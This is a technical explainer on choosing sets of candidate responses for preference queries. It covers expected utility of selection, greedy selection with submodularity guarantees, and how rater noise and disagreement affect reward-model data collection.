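Query iteration can stop at a set that isn't the best. At worst it ends with a single option, the best recommendation under the current belief, which leaves the rater nothing to compare. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this single-option outcome by starting with that recommendation and adding the favourites of a few raters drawn at random from the belief, provided that each of these raters strictly prefers their favourite to everything already in the set. The starting set then has a higher EUS than any single option, and T never lowers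 the EUS.

With a pool of thirty responses and pairs, a computer can check every pair, so the designer doesn't need query iteration. If the belief about the utilities is a normal distribution, sampling is unnecessary too, because the EUS of a pair has an exact formula, which Lin and colleagues use:

EUS = m₁Φ(d) + m₂Φ(−d) + sφ(d), where d = (m₁ − m₂)/s

Here m₁ and m₂ are the expected utilities of the two responses, s is the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. If both expected utilities equal m, the score is about m + 0.4s. A pair thus scores well when both responses are probably good and the designer is unsure which is better. Two near-copies with expected utilities of 2 have an s close to zero and score about 2. A pair with expected utilities of 2 and 1.5 and an s of 2 scores about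 2.57. EUS therefore avoids near-copies without measuring how similar the texts are.

Astudillo and colleagues tested the rule on six simulated problems, including preferences among 100 kinds of sushi and the design of an animated fire. Their simulated raters made errors, so the equivalence was no longer exact. When each question offered a pair, choosing by EUS still gave the best results on five of the six problems. One of the methods it beat, which chooses the question that gives the most information about which option is best, was also the slowest on every problem.

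Astudillo and colleagues compared EUS with expected improvement, a method developed for problems in which the experimenter measures each option's value directly. Expected improvement avoids options whose value is already well known, which makes sense for direct measurements because measuring the current favourite again is a waste. But with comparisons, the way to find out whether a new option is better than the favourite is to show them together. They proved that expected improvement can keep failing to do this for ever, so that its recommendations never get close to the best option. EUS does not avoid well-known options in this way. For someone collecting comparisons of responses, this is an argument for sometimes including a response already known to be good.

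Researchers have also approximated EUS where calculating it exactly is too hard. In *APRIL* (2012), an expert judges whether a learning agent's latest behaviour improves on the best so far, and the agent uses an approximation of EUS to choose which behaviour to show. The agent needed only a couple of dozen judgements, but the approximation loses the theoretical guarantees.

### The same result without probabilities

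Viappiani and Boutilier prove a parallel theorem, using worst-case regret, for a designer who can rule out some utility functions but has no basis for saying how likely the others are. The regret of a menu is the most a rater could lose by choosing from it instead of from the whole pool. The regret of a question is the most a rater could lose from the designer's best recommendation after the least helpful answer. The menu with the lowest worst-case regret also has the lowest worst-case regret as a question, and the proof again uses T.

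With the same five options, x5 is the safest single recommendation, because no rater's regret from getting it can exceed 0.5. But every pair that includes x5 is a poor menu, with a worst-case regret of at least 0.45. The best pair is again x1 and x4, with a worst-case regret of 0.07 both as a menu and as a question. The pair x3 and x5 is again a bad menu (0.5) but an excellent question (0.07).

This version suits designers who have no reliable starting belief. Its main drawback for preference data is that it can't easily accommodate raters who make mistakes, because one wrong answer could permanently rule out the rater's true utility function.

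### Where preference data differ from recommendations

Like EVOI, the theorem covers only the next question. Viappiani and Boutilier consider planning several questions ahead impractical for all but trivial problems. But Astudillo and colleagues show that if the designer repeats the one-step rule, always asking about the pair with the highest EUS, the expected loss from the final recommendation shrinks to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. Their proof is for pairs from a finite pool, under some technical conditions. It doesn't show how many questions planning further ahead would save.

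A more serious limit for preference data is the assumption that the goal is to make one good recommendation to the person who answers. Suppose a developer already knows that 30% of raters like brevity and 70% like thoroughness, but not which kind each new rater is. Showing a new rater a short answer and a long one is ideal for serving that rater, because their choice reveals which they prefer. But it doesn't help the developer train a single model for everyone, because the developer already knows the proportions, and one rater's choice doesn't help predict the next rater's.

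The proof also measures success by recommendations from the same pool that the question came from, but a reward model must also score bad responses and responses to other prompts. A response that no plausible rater would prefer adds nothing to the EUS of a set, so a designer who maximises EUS has no reason to show it. The Olmo 3 team, as described earlier, got better results by ensuring the losing response was clearly worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their labels came from a model and they trained by direct comparison, but it shows how much the goals of recommending responses and training a model can differ.

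The theorem applies directly to an assistant that shows a user two drafts and lets them keep one. It is also a reasonable guide when a developer wants one good response to each prompt, for instance as a training example, and raters largely agree about what is good. The developer can then use the response the rater picks, because it is also the best one to recommend given the rater's choice.

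## Adding options one at a time

For a rater who never errs, the set with the highest EUS is also the best question, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the size of the set and the pool. A designer can avoid most of this work by choosing the options one at a time, which is called *greedy selection*:

1. Start with the response that has the highest expected utility.
2. For each remaining response, calculate the EUS of the set with that response added.
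3. Add the response that gives the highest EUS.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has k responses.

| Pool | Options shown | Sets to score in an exhaustive search | Sets to score in greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 435 | 59 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 114 |
| 30 | 8 | 5,852,925 | 212 |
| 187 | 3 | 1,072,445 | 558 |
| 1,000 | 4 | about 41 billion | 3,994 |

Each score also takes little computation. For every sampled utility function, the designer records the highest utility in the set so far. The gain from a new response is the average amount by which its utility exceeds that value, counting zero wherever it doesn't.

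No known method always finds the best set and stays fast as k grows. Viappiani and Boutilier cite a proof by Price and Messinger that the problem is NP-complete in k, so computer scientists believe it has no fast general solution. If each response either satisfies a rater completely or is useless to them, the best set is the k responses that together satisfy the most raters. This is the maximum coverage problem, which *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives as a reason why problems of this general kind are hard.

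In practice k is usually small. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) uses EUS to help people overturn an automated decision, such as a refused loan. The system shows a user two to four possible plans, asks which is best, and updates its estimate of how hard each step is for that user. After a few questions, its plans required up to 50% less effort than plans from methods that ignored individual preferences. With k fixed at a small number, the time an exhaustive search takes depends on the size of the pool. The search is still quick for sets of up to four drawn from thirty responses. Greedy selection becomes useful when the pool has hundreds of candidates, or when the designer must choose sets for tens of thousands of prompts.

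### Diminishing returns

Greedy selection never removes an option, so an early choice can turn out badly. The damage is limited because EUS has diminishing returns. A function f of sets is *submodular* if adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first one. In symbols, if Q contains everything in S, and a is in neither, then

f(S with a) − f(S) ≥ f(Q with a) − f(Q)

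EUS has this property when raters never err. For a single utility function, the value of a set is the highest utility of any option in it. Adding an option a raises that value by the amount a beats the current best, or by nothing if it doesn't. Because Q contains all of S, its best option is at least as good as the best in S, so adding a to Q raises the value by no more than adding it to S. This is true for every utility function the rater might have, so it is also true for the average over the belief. By the same reasoning, adding an option never lowers EUS, a property called *monotonicity*.

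For example, with the five options from the previous section, adding x3 to a set that contains only x2 raises EUS by 0.104, but adding it to a set that contains x1 and x2 raises EUS by only 0.006. This is because x3 appeals to raters who care mostly about the second feature, and x1 already serves most of them well.

The result doesn't require the utilities of different options to be independent. Shperberg and Shimony (2017), in *Some Properties of Batch Value of Information in the Selection Problem*, cite a general lemma that the expected maximum of a set of random quantities is monotone and submodular, no matter how the quantities depend on each other. This matters because the utilities of responses to a prompt are usually strongly related; for example, a rater who likes one short answer will probably like another.

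### How far greedy selection can fall short

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that, for any monotone submodular function that is zero for the empty set, greedy selection reaches at least

1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the best possible value. That is 75% for two options, 70% for three and 68% for four. The percentage keeps falling as k grows, but never below 63%.

To prove this, let OPT be the EUS of the best set of k options, and let G be the set greedy selection has built so far. Suppose we add all k options of the best set to G, one at a time. The enlarged set contains the best set, so by monotonicity its EUS is at least OPT. Together, the k additions therefore raise the EUS by at least the difference between OPT and the EUS of G.

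By submodularity, each of those options would add at least as much if the designer added it directly to G, before the others. So the k separate gains add up to at least the gap, and the largest is at least 1/k of the gap. Greedy selection takes the largest gain in the pool, so its next step closes at least 1/k of the gap.

The gap starts at OPT, because the empty set has value zero. Each step leaves at most (k − 1)/k of the gap, so after k steps at most ((k − 1)/k)^k of OPT remains. For pairs (k = 2), each step at least halves the gap, so at most a quarter of OPT remains after both.

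Greedy selection can do as badly as the bound allows. Suppose there are four equally common types of rater, and each wants one thing from an answer about a piece of software: example code, an explanation, a warning about side effects, or a link to the manual. An answer is worth 1 to a rater if it includes what they want and 0 if it doesn't. Answer A has the code and the explanation, B has the warning and the link, and C has the code and the warning. Showing A and B satisfies everyone, for an EUS of 1. But all three answers have an expected utility of 0.5, and if greedy selection happens to start with C, the second answer can satisfy only one more type. The EUS is then 0.75. (This doesn't depend on an unlucky tie. If C is very slightly better written than the others, greedy selection will always start with it.)

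A designer with some computing time to spare can improve the guarantee. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analysed a method that tries every possible starting set of q options, completes each one greedily, and keeps the best result. It reaches at least

1 − ((k − q)/k) × ((k − q − 1)/(k − q))^(k − q)

of the optimum. With q = 1, which means trying every response as the first option, this is 83% for three options and 78% for four. They also proved that no method with a comparable amount of computation can guarantee more for submodular functions in general. For sets of four from a pool of thirty, it takes about 2,500 scores, compared with 27,405 for an exhaustive search. For pairs it is the same as an exhaustive search, because every response gets a turn as the first option and the second step finds its best partner.

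### Starting with a compromise

Viappiani and Boutilier give a simpler version of the laptop example in which greedy selection makes a clear mistake. The only users are the editor and the traveller, who are equally likely.

| Laptop | Utility to editor | Utility to traveller | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |

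The best pair is A and D, which gives both users their favourite and has an EUS of 1. Greedy selection starts with B or C, because each is tolerable for both users. If it starts with B, the best addition is D, which gives the traveller their favourite but leaves the editor with B, so the EUS is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. If it starts with C, it adds A, and the EUS is also 0.8. Showing the two laptops with the highest expected utilities, B and C, would give an EUS of 0.6.

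In the five-option example the loss is much smaller. Greedy selection starts with x2, which has the highest expected utility at 0.550. The second step compares these four pairs:

| Added to x2 | EUS | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.662 | 0.112 |
| x3 | 0.654 | 0.104 |
| x4 | 0.567 | 0.017 |
| x5 | 0.560 | 0.010 |

Greedy selection therefore chooses x2 and x1, with an EUS of 0.662. This is 98% of the optimum, which is 0.674 for x1 and x4. The mistake is the same kind as in the laptop example. Option x2 is a good compromise, but once x1 is available for raters who prefer the second feature, x4 is on average better than x2 for the other raters.

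The greedy sets do even better as questions. The user's choice between any two laptops shows which of the two types they are, so the designer can then recommend their favourite. The pair B and D has an EPU of 1, the same as A and D. The pair x2 and x1 has an EPU of 0.672, compared with 0.674 for the best question.

The designer can also improve a greedy set with little extra computation by applying the operator T, described in the previous section, which replaces each option with the best recommendation for the raters who would choose it. Applying T to laptops B and D gives A and D, and applying it to x2 and x1 gives x4 and x1. In both examples, one step turns the greedy set into the best one. Viappiani and Boutilier list the greedy set as one possible starting point for query iteration. Since T never lowers EUS for raters who don't err, the result keeps the greedy guarantee. It seems sensible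 to apply T to the greedy set whenever the pool is too large to search exhaustively.

### Skipping most of the calculations

Submodularity can also make greedy selection faster. A response's gain cannot increase as the set grows, so its gain in an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. The designer can sort the responses by their most recent gains and recalculate from the top of the list. Once the best recalculated gain is higher than the next response's old gain, the designer can stop, because no remaining response can have a higher gain. This method, called *lazy evaluation*, selects the same set as the full calculation, apart from ties.

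Suppose the designer wants to add a third option to x2 and x1. The old gains, from the table above, are 0.104 for x3, 0.017 for x4 and 0.010 for x5. The designer recalculates x3 first and finds that its gain has fallen to 0.006, because most of its supporters prefer x1. The old gain of x4 is higher than that, so the designer recalculates it too and finds that it is still 0.017. The old gain of x5 is only 0.010, so the designer can skip x5 and add x4. The resulting set has an EUS of 0.679, very close to the 0.680 of the best three, x1, x3 and x4.

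Skipping one calculation saves little, but with hundreds of candidates, most may never need recalculating. Viappiani and Boutilier say that after the first round a few calculations are often enough. The second round may be an exception, because the "gains" from the first round are whole expected utilities. In this example, they are between 0.375 and 0.515 for the four remaining options, while no gain in the second round is above 0.112. The designer had to recalculate all four because none of the old numbers was low enough to rule an option out.

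### What the 75% applies to

The bound is a percentage of the total EUS or EPU, and a designer may get most of that total without asking anything. In the five-option example, the best question has an EPU of 0.674, and 75% of that is about 0.51. But recommending x2 without asking a question gives 0.55. So the 75% bound alone doesn't guarantee that the greedy question is worth asking.

Starting the proof one step later gives a guarantee for EVOI, the value of asking. Greedy selection's first step picks the best single recommendation, and the gap between its value and OPT is the highest possible EVOI. With pairs, the second step closes at least half of this gap, so the greedy pair has at least half the EVOI of the best pair. The guarantee is 56% for three options and 58% for four. In the five-option example, the greedy pair's EUS is 0.112 above that of the best single recommendation, out of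 a possible 0.124. In the example with four types of software user, the second answer adds 0.25 to EUS out of a possible 0.5, which is exactly the guaranteed half.

The 75% guarantee also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* notes that the theorem requires the function to be zero for the empty set and never to fall when the set grows. That is natural for laptops with scores between 0 and 1, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. If the designer adds 10 to every utility in the five-option example, greedy selection chooses the same options, but the best pair is now worth 10.674, and 75% of that is about 8. The worst option in the pool, x3, has an expected utility of 10.375, so showing any option would satisfy the bound.

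Negative scores cause the opposite problem, because an option with a negative utility would be worth less than an empty set. The designer could raise every score until none is negative, but this makes the percentage less meaningful. The guarantee of half the best EVOI is more useful for reward models because it depends only on differences between utilities, which don't change when every score is raised by the same amount.

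### Why the other scores don't work this way

The proof doesn't cover building the set by repeatedly adding whichever option most increases EPU or mutual information, because neither score is submodular in the options. A rater who sees only one response has no choice to make, so the answer gives no information. In the five-option example, x5 adds nothing to EPU if it is the first option in the set, but it adds 0.123 if x3 is already there. Under diminishing returns, the second gain could not be larger than the first. Mutual information also violates diminishing returns. It is zero for any response shown alone, so the first step of a greedy search would be a tie among all thirty.

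Adding an option can make a question worse. If the designer adds x1 to the set {x3, x5}, the EPU falls from 0.673 to 0.652 because x1 attracts raters from both sides, including many with weights in the middle. The designer then can't separate the raters who should get x1 from those who should get x4 as well as before. Mutual information can also fall. If every type of laptop buyer likes one machine best, adding it to any set makes the answer completely predictable.

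EPU still has an indirect guarantee through EUS. For pairs, the greedy set has at least 75% of the best possible EUS, its EPU is at least as high as its EUS, and the best EUS equals the best EPU when raters never err. Mutual information has no such connection to EUS. A set can have high EUS because it serves a rare type of rater with very strong preferences, but raters will then choose the same response nearly every time, so their answers carry little information. A designer who wants the most informative set of three or four responses should search exhaustively if possible. If the pool is too large, it is reasonable to start from the most informative pair and add to it, though this method has no guarantee.

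The difference between the scores comes from what the decision-maker may choose after seeing the answer. Shperberg and Shimony study it using the example of a buyer who wants one case of wine and can taste some of the cases first. Their counterexample has one case with a known value of 10 and three uncertain ones. Cases 1 and 2 are each worth either 5 or 13, and case 3 either 0 or 18. The values are linked so that an even number of the three uncertain cases always have their higher value.

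Tasting case 1 alone is worth 1.5 on average, because half the time the buyer gains 3 by switching to it. Tasting case 2 alone is also worth 1.5. But tasting both reveals the quality of case 3 as well, so the two tastings together are worth 4.75, more than three times as much as either alone. If the shop only lets the buyer take the known case or one they have tasted, tasting both is worth just 2.25, and returns diminish again. EUS has this restriction, since the rater can only take something in the set, but EPU does not.

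Greedy selection can still have a weaker guarantee when a function has diminishing returns only approximately. A function is *weakly submodular* if the separate gains of several items add up to at least a fraction γ of their joint gain. Each step closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap, so the guarantee becomes 1 − (1 − γ/k)^k, which is 42% for γ = 0.5 and three options. *EXACT* (2026) uses a guarantee of this type for a related task, choosing a few attributes that guide a language model's answers towards one user's preferences. On a real dataset with three attributes, greedy selection came close to the best set from an exhaustive search. The weaker guarantee doesn't help with mutual information, because two responses are worth nothing separately but something together, which makes γ zero.

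### One question or many

The proof's bound applies only to choosing the options within a single choice query, not to greedily choosing the best next question. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that the value of information from several observations is not submodular even in very simple probabilistic models, because it can take several observations to change a decision. This happened in the earlier example, where the designer needed two votes for the short answer before changing the recommendation.

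According to Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015), in *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, repeatedly choosing the test with the highest immediate value can do arbitrarily badly. Their remedy is to replace the value of information with another score that does have diminishing returns as answers come in. It treats each possible decision as a region containing the hypotheses for which that decision is good enough, and rewards questions that help to confine the remaining hypotheses to one region. They tested it on four problems, one of which was learning preferences from comparisons, and it clearly beat one-step value of information in most settings. Its guarantee is on the total cost of the questions, which can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the overlap between regions and with the rarity of the least likely hypothesis. (Choosing a whole batch of comparisons before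 any answers arrive is a separate problem with its own methods.)

### Greedy selection on rental flats

Viappiani and Boutilier tested greedy selection on a university's database of 187 rental flats, each with ten features such as price, size, neighbourhood and distance from the university. They gave simulated users random preferences over these features, and in the trials described here the users never made mistakes. In each round, the system showed a user two flats, updated its belief after the answer, and named the flat it would recommend. The researchers measured how much utility the user would lose by taking that flat instead of their true favourite.

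Across 30 simulated users, greedy selection did almost as well as an exhaustive search for the highest EUS. It found the best flat after roughly 10 to 15 questions, whether the preference weights came from a uniform or a normal distribution. Query iteration did reasonably well, but not as well as greedy selection. It worked slightly better when it started from the favourites of randomly drawn users than when it started from random flats.

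With three flats per question, an exhaustive search was too slow to include in the trial, so the researchers instead added the simple rule of showing the three flats with the highest expected utilities. This rule did poorly in the early rounds, as the example of laptops B and C would suggest, but gradually caught up with query iteration. With five flats per question and normally distributed weights, query iteration was nearly as good as greedy selection. Viappiani and Boutilier think this is because the starting belief was more informative, which made the randomly drawn favourites better starting points.

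The average times to choose one set show how quickly an exhaustive search becomes impractical:

| Database | Options shown | Exhaustive search | Greedy selection | Query iteration from sampled favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 flats | 2 | 2.55 s | 0.06 s | 0.01 s |
| 187 flats | 3 | 97.95 s | 0.07 s | 0.01 s |
| 506 houses | 2 | 41.26 s | 0.06 s | 0.01 s |

These times don't include updating the belief. Viappiani and Boutilier represented the belief with 50,000 sampled utility functions and had to draw new ones every four to eight questions. Drawing them took 30 to 60 seconds, which for pairs of flats was much longer than even the exhaustive search. A designer who wants a faster system should therefore check how long belief updates take before replacing an exact search with a greedy one.

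The trials favoured every method that used a belief, because the system started with the exact distribution from which the researchers had drawn the users. Its model of utility, a sum of separate contributions from each feature, was also correct. A designer working with written responses has neither advantage, and a wrong belief can make the set with the highest calculated EUS a poor one for real raters. However, a wrong belief would harm an exhaustive search as well. Given the same belief, greedy selection in the trials lost very little compared with the exact method, far less than the 25% that the bound allows.

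## How rater mistakes weaken the guarantee

The results so far assume that a rater always picks the option they like best. Real raters make mistakes, and how much these weaken the guarantee depends on which questions they affect. Viappiani and Boutilier study two kinds of rater. The first errs equally often on every question, like someone who occasionally clicks the wrong button. The second errs more often when they like the options almost equally, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

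### Mistakes at a constant rate

In the constant noise model, a rater choosing among k options picks each option other than their favourite with the same small probability β, and picks the favourite with probability 1 − (k − 1)β. With four options and β = 0.05, the rater picks their favourite 85% of the time.

Under this model, the best set of responses to offer a rater is still the best set to ask about. As before, the proof compares two procedures. In the first, the rater answers a question and gets the best recommendation given that answer. In the second, the rater chooses directly from all the recommendations the question could lead to. Either way, the rater gets one recommendation with high probability and each of the others with probability β. The likely one is the rater's favourite when they choose directly but might not be when they answer a question, so choosing directly is at least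 as good.

Once raters make mistakes, adding an option to a set can lower its EUS. In the five-option example with β = 0.1, the pair x1 and x4 has an EUS of 0.641. Adding x5, which is nobody's favourite, lowers it to 0.613 because the rater then picks x5 one time in ten. Adding x3 instead, the best third option for raters who never err, still lowers it to 0.615, and no set of three does better than 0.631. This is why the theorem now covers sets of *at most* k options.

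EUS still has diminishing returns but is no longer monotone. The proof of the 75% bound needs both properties, so Viappiani and Boutilier use a randomised version of greedy selection, which at each step draws from the k most promising options instead of always taking the best. This version guarantees only 1/e of the optimum, or about 37%, on average over its random draws.

A designer who fixes the number of options in advance can do better. For a set of exactly k options, the definition rearranges to

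EUS = (1 − kβ) × (EUS if raters never erred) + β × (sum of the options' expected utilities)

If no utility is negative, neither part of the formula decreases as the set grows, and both have diminishing returns. Ordinary greedy selection on this formula therefore keeps the earlier guarantee of 75% for pairs, provided k is held fixed throughout. If smaller sets are allowed, the designer can repeat the process for each size and keep the best result.

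### Mistakes on close calls

In the logistic noise model, the rater follows Luce's choice rule, with every utility multiplied by a precision γ. A higher γ means fewer mistakes. The earlier formulas implicitly set γ to 1, so the scale of the utilities reflects how reliable raters are. Reward model training does the same, which means a reward model's scores are in units for which γ = 1. In the five-option example, the utilities lie between 0 and 1, so γ must be specified separately.

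Under logistic noise, EUS also no longer has diminishing returns. Suppose γ = 1 and a rater values three responses at 2, 1 and 0. Adding the middle response to a set containing only the best one lowers EUS by 0.27, because the rater sometimes picks it by mistake. Adding it to a set containing the best and the worst lowers EUS by only 0.19, because it also draws some picks away from the worst response. With diminishing returns, the drop for the larger set would be at least as big as the drop for the smaller one.

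Fortunately, there is a limit to how much logistic noise can cost, because serious mistakes are rare and common mistakes are minor. Take two options whose utilities differ by z. The rater picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(γz)) and loses z by doing so, so the expected loss is

δ(z) = z / (1 + e^(γz))

This is zero when z = 0, rises, and then falls back towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

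1 + e^(γz) = γz e^(γz), or (γz − 1)e^(γz) = 1

Dividing both sides by e turns this into (γz − 1)e^(γz − 1) = 1/e. The Lambert W function, written L(x), is the number y for which ye^y = x, so γz − 1 = L(1/e), which is about 0.279. The worst gap is thus z = 1.279/γ, at which the rater errs 22% of the time. To find the loss there, replace the denominator of δ with γz e^(γz), which leaves e^(−γz)/γ. The equation for the worst gap also says that e^(−γz) = γz − 1, so the largest possible loss is

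L(1/e)/γ ≈ 0.279/γ

With k options, the loss is largest when one option is best and the other k − 1 are tied for second. That loss is L((k − 1)/e)/γ, which is 0.463/γ for three options and 0.604/γ for four. Because this limit holds for every utility function, it also holds on average over any belief about the utility function.

These amounts are too small for the rater to judge reliably. If two options differed by 0.279/γ, the rater would pick the better one only 57% of the time.

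The best offer's EUS is within the same limit, L((k − 1)/e)/γ, of the best question's EPU. To see why, suppose the rater is offered the recommendations from the best question under logistic noise. A rater who never erred would do at least as well choosing from them as answering the question, and a rater who does err loses at most that amount.

### What the floor guarantees

Suppose a designer ignores the noise and builds a pair greedily, as if raters never erred. The pair's share of the best possible EUS, and of the best possible EPU, is at least

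75% − (0.279/γ) / (best EUS if raters never erred)

In the five-option example, the best such EUS is 0.674. The table compares the floor with the values that Viappiani and Boutilier calculated.

| | γ = 10 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that noise can cost a pair | 0.028 | 0.279 |
| Guaranteed share for the greedy pair | 71% | 34% |
| EVOI of the best question | 0.112 | 0.020 |
| EVOI of x1 and x4, the best pair without noise | 0.112 | 0.010 |
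| EVOI of x1 and x2, the greedy pair | 0.103 | 0.005 |

At γ = 10 the noise hardly matters. At γ = 1, even a rater for whom the options differ by 1, the largest gap in the example, errs 27% of the time. The best pair to ask about is then x3 and x4, because raters tend to have stronger preferences between them and so answer more reliably. A designer who ignored the noise and asked about x1 and x4 would lose half the value of asking, and one who used the greedy pair would lose three quarters.

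The guarantee still holds at γ = 1, where the EPU of x1 and x4 is 98% of the best possible. As with the 75% bound, a share of the total EPU is a poor measure of the value of asking, so a floor for EVOI is more useful. The EVOI of x1 and x4 is at least 0.124 − 0.279/γ, where 0.124 is its value without noise. This floor is 0.096 at γ = 10, but it guarantees nothing for γ below about 2.2. When raters are this unreliable, the designer should calculate EPU directly with the noisy response model, which is practical for a small pool.

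### Losses in practice

Viappiani and Boutilier also measured the loss for every pair of items in their databases of rental flats and houses.

| γ | Limit | Average, flats | Largest, flats | Average, houses | Largest, houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.165 | 0.218 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| 30 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 0.006 |

When γ is high, the average loss is far below the limit because most pairs differ by too much for the rater to confuse them. At γ = 1, the average loss is about 60% of the limit, so the limit isn't very loose for unreliable raters.

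In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulated interviews, greedy selection chose options as if users never erred, although the belief update allowed for mistakes. With three flats per question, it found the best flat after about five questions at γ = 20 and about twelve at γ = 5. With pairs of houses at γ = 5, it usually found the best house, but in a few runs it got stuck on a worse one. Query iteration started from sampled favourites did well in the same test. They conclude that the theoretical guarantee may not be enough in practice. They also tried choosing sets by the EUS of a noisy rater, but saw no advantage.

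### Estimating noise from agreement

A designer can estimate γ by giving the same comparison to two raters. Assume that they share one utility function, err independently, and face the same gap on every pair. The calculation is then the same as for one rater who answers twice, and an agreement rate of A means that each is right with probability

p = ½ + ½√(2A − 1)

If two raters agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, γ times the gap between the two responses' scores is then log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.65. The agreement rate determines only this product, so the value of γ depends on the scale of the scores. If the designer scores responses from 0 to 1 and a typical gap is 0.3, γ is about 5.5.

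Published agreement rates vary with the material and with how researchers count ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two raters both picked a side, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% raw agreement if each side wins half the time. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a double-blind check on 5% of the pairs found about 80% agreement among people following a rubric. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs and agreed 71.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement in a check of 300 pairs.

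| What people compared | Agreement | Chance that each is right | γ × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from six models, ties left out | about 84% | 91% | 2.3 |
| Legal answers, with a rubric | about 80% | 89% | 2.1 |
| Research reports | 71% | 83% | 1.6 |
| Answers from two models to 300 prompts | nearly 80% | 89% | 2.1 |

The last two columns depend on the assumption of equal gaps. Agreement of 73% could also occur if raters guess at random on half the pairs and are right 98% of the time on the rest, which would make them right 74% of the time overall instead of 84%. Leaving out ties also makes raters look more reliable than they are on the full set, because it removes many of the close pairs.

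When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged a pair again, they chose the same side in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 they had first called "slightly better". By the formula above, γ times the gap is about 1.7 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. Consistency should rise with the gap under logistic noise but not under constant noise, so this is some evidence for logistic noise, though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

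A model can match a rater's labels more often than two raters match each other, though researchers sometimes treat agreement between raters as a ceiling for models. Two raters can disagree because either of them erred, but a perfect model disagrees with a rater only when the rater errs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls the 71.4% agreement between its experts a practical upper bound, and attributes most of the remaining errors of a model with 65.7% accuracy to ambiguous pairs. If each expert is right 83% of the time, a perfect model would match one expert's label 83% of the time, so this model has more room to improve than the comparison with 71.4% suggests.

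### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

All of these estimates assume that raters want the same thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for inattention, unclear guidelines and errors, which better procedures can reduce. It treats disagreement from raters' beliefs and experience as signal. Both kinds of disagreement lower agreement rates. Experts judging research reports agreed more about law than about the arts, but we can't tell from the rates alone whether the arts experts were less careful or had more varied tastes.

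In the earlier population, 30% of raters like brevity and 70% like thoroughness. If nobody makes mistakes, two raters chosen at random agree 58% of the time. A designer who treats every disagreement as noise would conclude that everyone prefers long answers by a reward difference of 0.85 and that each rater errs 30% of the time. A model trained on that reward would favour long answers for everyone, and collecting more labels would only make the designer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

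The designer would also stop asking useful questions. Assuming that everyone shares a known preference, the designer would calculate an EVOI of zero for asking a new user to choose between a short and a long answer. But the choice would show whether the user is among the 30% for whom the usual recommendation is wrong. If each user's preferred length is worth 1.4 more to them than the other, the question is worth 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42.

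Giving each rater their own precision doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the shared difference in reward by a rater-specific number, so that careful raters count for more. A careful rater who prefers brevity picks the "wrong" answer every time, so such a model would treat them as unreliable. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collects experts' preferences among answers to mental healthcare questions, partly guards against this. Its model gives each annotator a slope and an offset but keeps the slope between 0.5 and 2 to preserve most of the differences between annotators.

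Single anonymous comparisons can't show whether a 70/30 split comes from two groups with different preferences or from one group that makes mistakes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Recording who gave each answer and asking some raters the same question twice also provides evidence about whether a split reflects disagreement or error.

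Suppose raters agree with their own earlier answers 82% of the time, which means that each names their own favourite 90% of the time. If they all shared one preference, different raters would also agree 82% of the time. With the 70/30 population, they would agree only 55% of the time. For pairs that split people in the same way, the share m who hold the majority preference follows from

(2m − 1)² = (2 × agreement between people − 1) / (2 × agreement with oneself − 1)

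Here that is 0.10/0.64 = 0.16, so m = 70%. The repeat has to come late enough that raters don't remember their first answer.

The designer can then set γ in the response model from how often raters agree with themselves, and represent differences between raters as different utility functions in the belief. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes a simpler approach, with a reward model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The standard deviation can show where opinions are divided, but it can't identify who holds which view on its own.

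Disagreement between raters is easy to miss in summary scores. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the labels of crowdworkers and experts in the MultiPref dataset. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, but their labels produced the same ranking of the six models. On a leaderboard of ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing the ranking. Identical rankings of a few models therefore don't show that one group of raters can safely replace the other.

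### Mistakes that lean one way

Designers can also make the opposite error and treat noise as a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same exchange more than once in the PRISM dataset. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Of 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 25 concerned content on which nobody would have a stable preference. A personalised reward model would have no real preference to learn from such ratings.

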